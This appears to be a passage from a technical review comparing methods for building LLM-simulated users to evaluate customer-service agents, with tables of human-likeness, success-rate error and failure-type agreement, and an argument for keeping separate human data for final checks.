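The vectors carry information about individuals. In a comparison like the one Zhu and colleagues used, simulated users matched 38% of the real user's traits when given that user's vector and 21% when given someone else's. The evidence for generating new vectors is weaker. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, coverage of human behaviour was 0.83 with new vectors and 0.77 with vectors reused from the training data, and coverage of writing style was almost the same for both.

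### Sounding human and failing like a human

CUE's training uses no information about whether the agent succeeded, so Kantharuban and Mueller could test outcomes separately. The table shows their results for replayed users. Human-likeness is the average probability from a classifier with the same 19 features that PPol uses. The last column measures agreement on the kind of failure, such as a wrong tool argument or a needless transfer to a colleague, in pairs of conversations where the agent was at fault with both the person and the simulated user. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

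| Simulated user | Human-likeness | Agent's success | Error in success rate | Same kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 61% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini, plain prompt | – | 70% | 9 points | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, PPol | 0.67 | 39% | 22 points | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, RealUserSim | 0.19 | 50% | 11 points | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, CUE | 0.53 | 70% | 9 points | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, plain prompt | – | 40% | 21 points | 0.14 |
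| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol | 0.89 | 27% | 34 points | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, RealUserSim | 0.28 | 29% | 32 points | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE | 0.57 | 73% | 12 points | 0.22 |

PPol with Gemini had the highest human-likeness score and the largest error in the agent's success rate. The simulated user was at fault in 88% of its failed conversations, compared with 21% for human users. A simulated customer who withholds order numbers and answers one question at a time may write like a person but never give the agent the information required for the task. By contrast, a language model could nearly always tell the plain GPT-5.4 mini simulator from a person, but that simulator's error in the success rate was only 9 points.

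CUE had a smaller error than the plain prompt with Gemini and the same error with GPT-5.4 mini. With the small Llama model, its error was larger, at 35 points against 21 for the plain prompt. CUE's simulated users also made the agent's job too easy with both newer models, so an evaluator relying on them would overestimate the agent.

CUE does better on kinds of failure with both newer models, but every score is low and is based on fewer than 80 pairs. With GPT-5.4 mini, the 95% intervals for CUE (0.15 to 0.31) and the plain prompt (0.09 to 0.21) overlap. When CUE generated new users, about 18% of the agent's failures would have to change kind to match the human distribution, compared with 24% for the plain prompt. With Gemini, the figures were 28% and 35%.

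A language model labelled these failures. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 and needed to correct only one label in the last batch. Attributing fault is still partly a matter of judgement, since Seshadri and colleagues read a different agent's failures themselves and blamed people far more often.

A simulated user can produce the same reward as a real person without behaving like one, as one shop task shows. The customer wants to exchange earbuds for the cheapest other pair in the same order that has the same water resistance. The real participant lost track of the "same order" condition and approved a cheaper pair from the catalogue, so the agent got a reward of 0. CUE's customer approved the same wrong pair, although none of its commands mentioned earbuds or told it to make a mistake. The plain simulator chose correctly. RealUserSim and UserLM also produced rewards of 0, but only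 because their customers made up order or item numbers, so no exchange took place. CUE's customer chose correctly in two other runs, so its match with the real participant may have been luck.

CUE is not much better at predicting which individual conversations will fail. Its agreement with people on success and failure was 0.57 with GPT-5.4 mini and 0.62 with Gemini. Unrelated outcomes with the same success rates would score about 0.5.

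The comparison also doesn't show which part of CUE helps. CUE's simulators received example messages from its training data, while RealUserSim's received none, because its examples would have come from the conversation under test.

Some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. In SimulatorArena's writing tasks, document scores from conversations with CUE using GPT-5.4 mini differed from those of the human conversations by an average of 2.2 points out of 10, compared with 5.8 for RealUserSim. Scores for two people doing the same task typically differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

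### Separate data for building and checking

A method tends to do best on the measure that guided its development. PPol was far ahead of CUE on the 19 features with both newer models. When a language model compared whole conversations instead, PPol was ahead with GPT-5.4 mini, but CUE was slightly ahead with Gemini.

Chance accounts for part of this effect. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a simulator, and each version's score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 5.6 points better than it is. Testing that version on new human conversations removes this advantage.

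New conversations don't help if the measure leaves out something important. Message length and politeness are poor predictors of whether a customer eventually provides an order number, so a search that rewards only such features can produce simulated customers who never do. Finding this problem requires a different kind of measure, such as the agent's success rate with people.

Human data for the final check should therefore come from people and tasks that played no part in building the simulator. The studies here often don't meet this standard. Most of RealUserSim's manuals drew on the conversations under test. CUE's replays start from a vector of the completed human conversation, which may contain information about how it ended, although CUE's results on success rates were about as good with newly generated users. PPol learned from the same User-Sim Index study that Kantharuban and Mueller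 used as their test, and in their comparison it also had access to the test tasks. It made large errors in success rate despite these advantages.

Holding data back doesn't require a large dataset. If Kantharuban and Mueller had reserved half of their 483 human conversations for a final check, the standard error of the human success rate would have been about three percentage points. That is small enough to detect most of the errors in the table, though conversations with a single agent can't be used to check rankings of agents.
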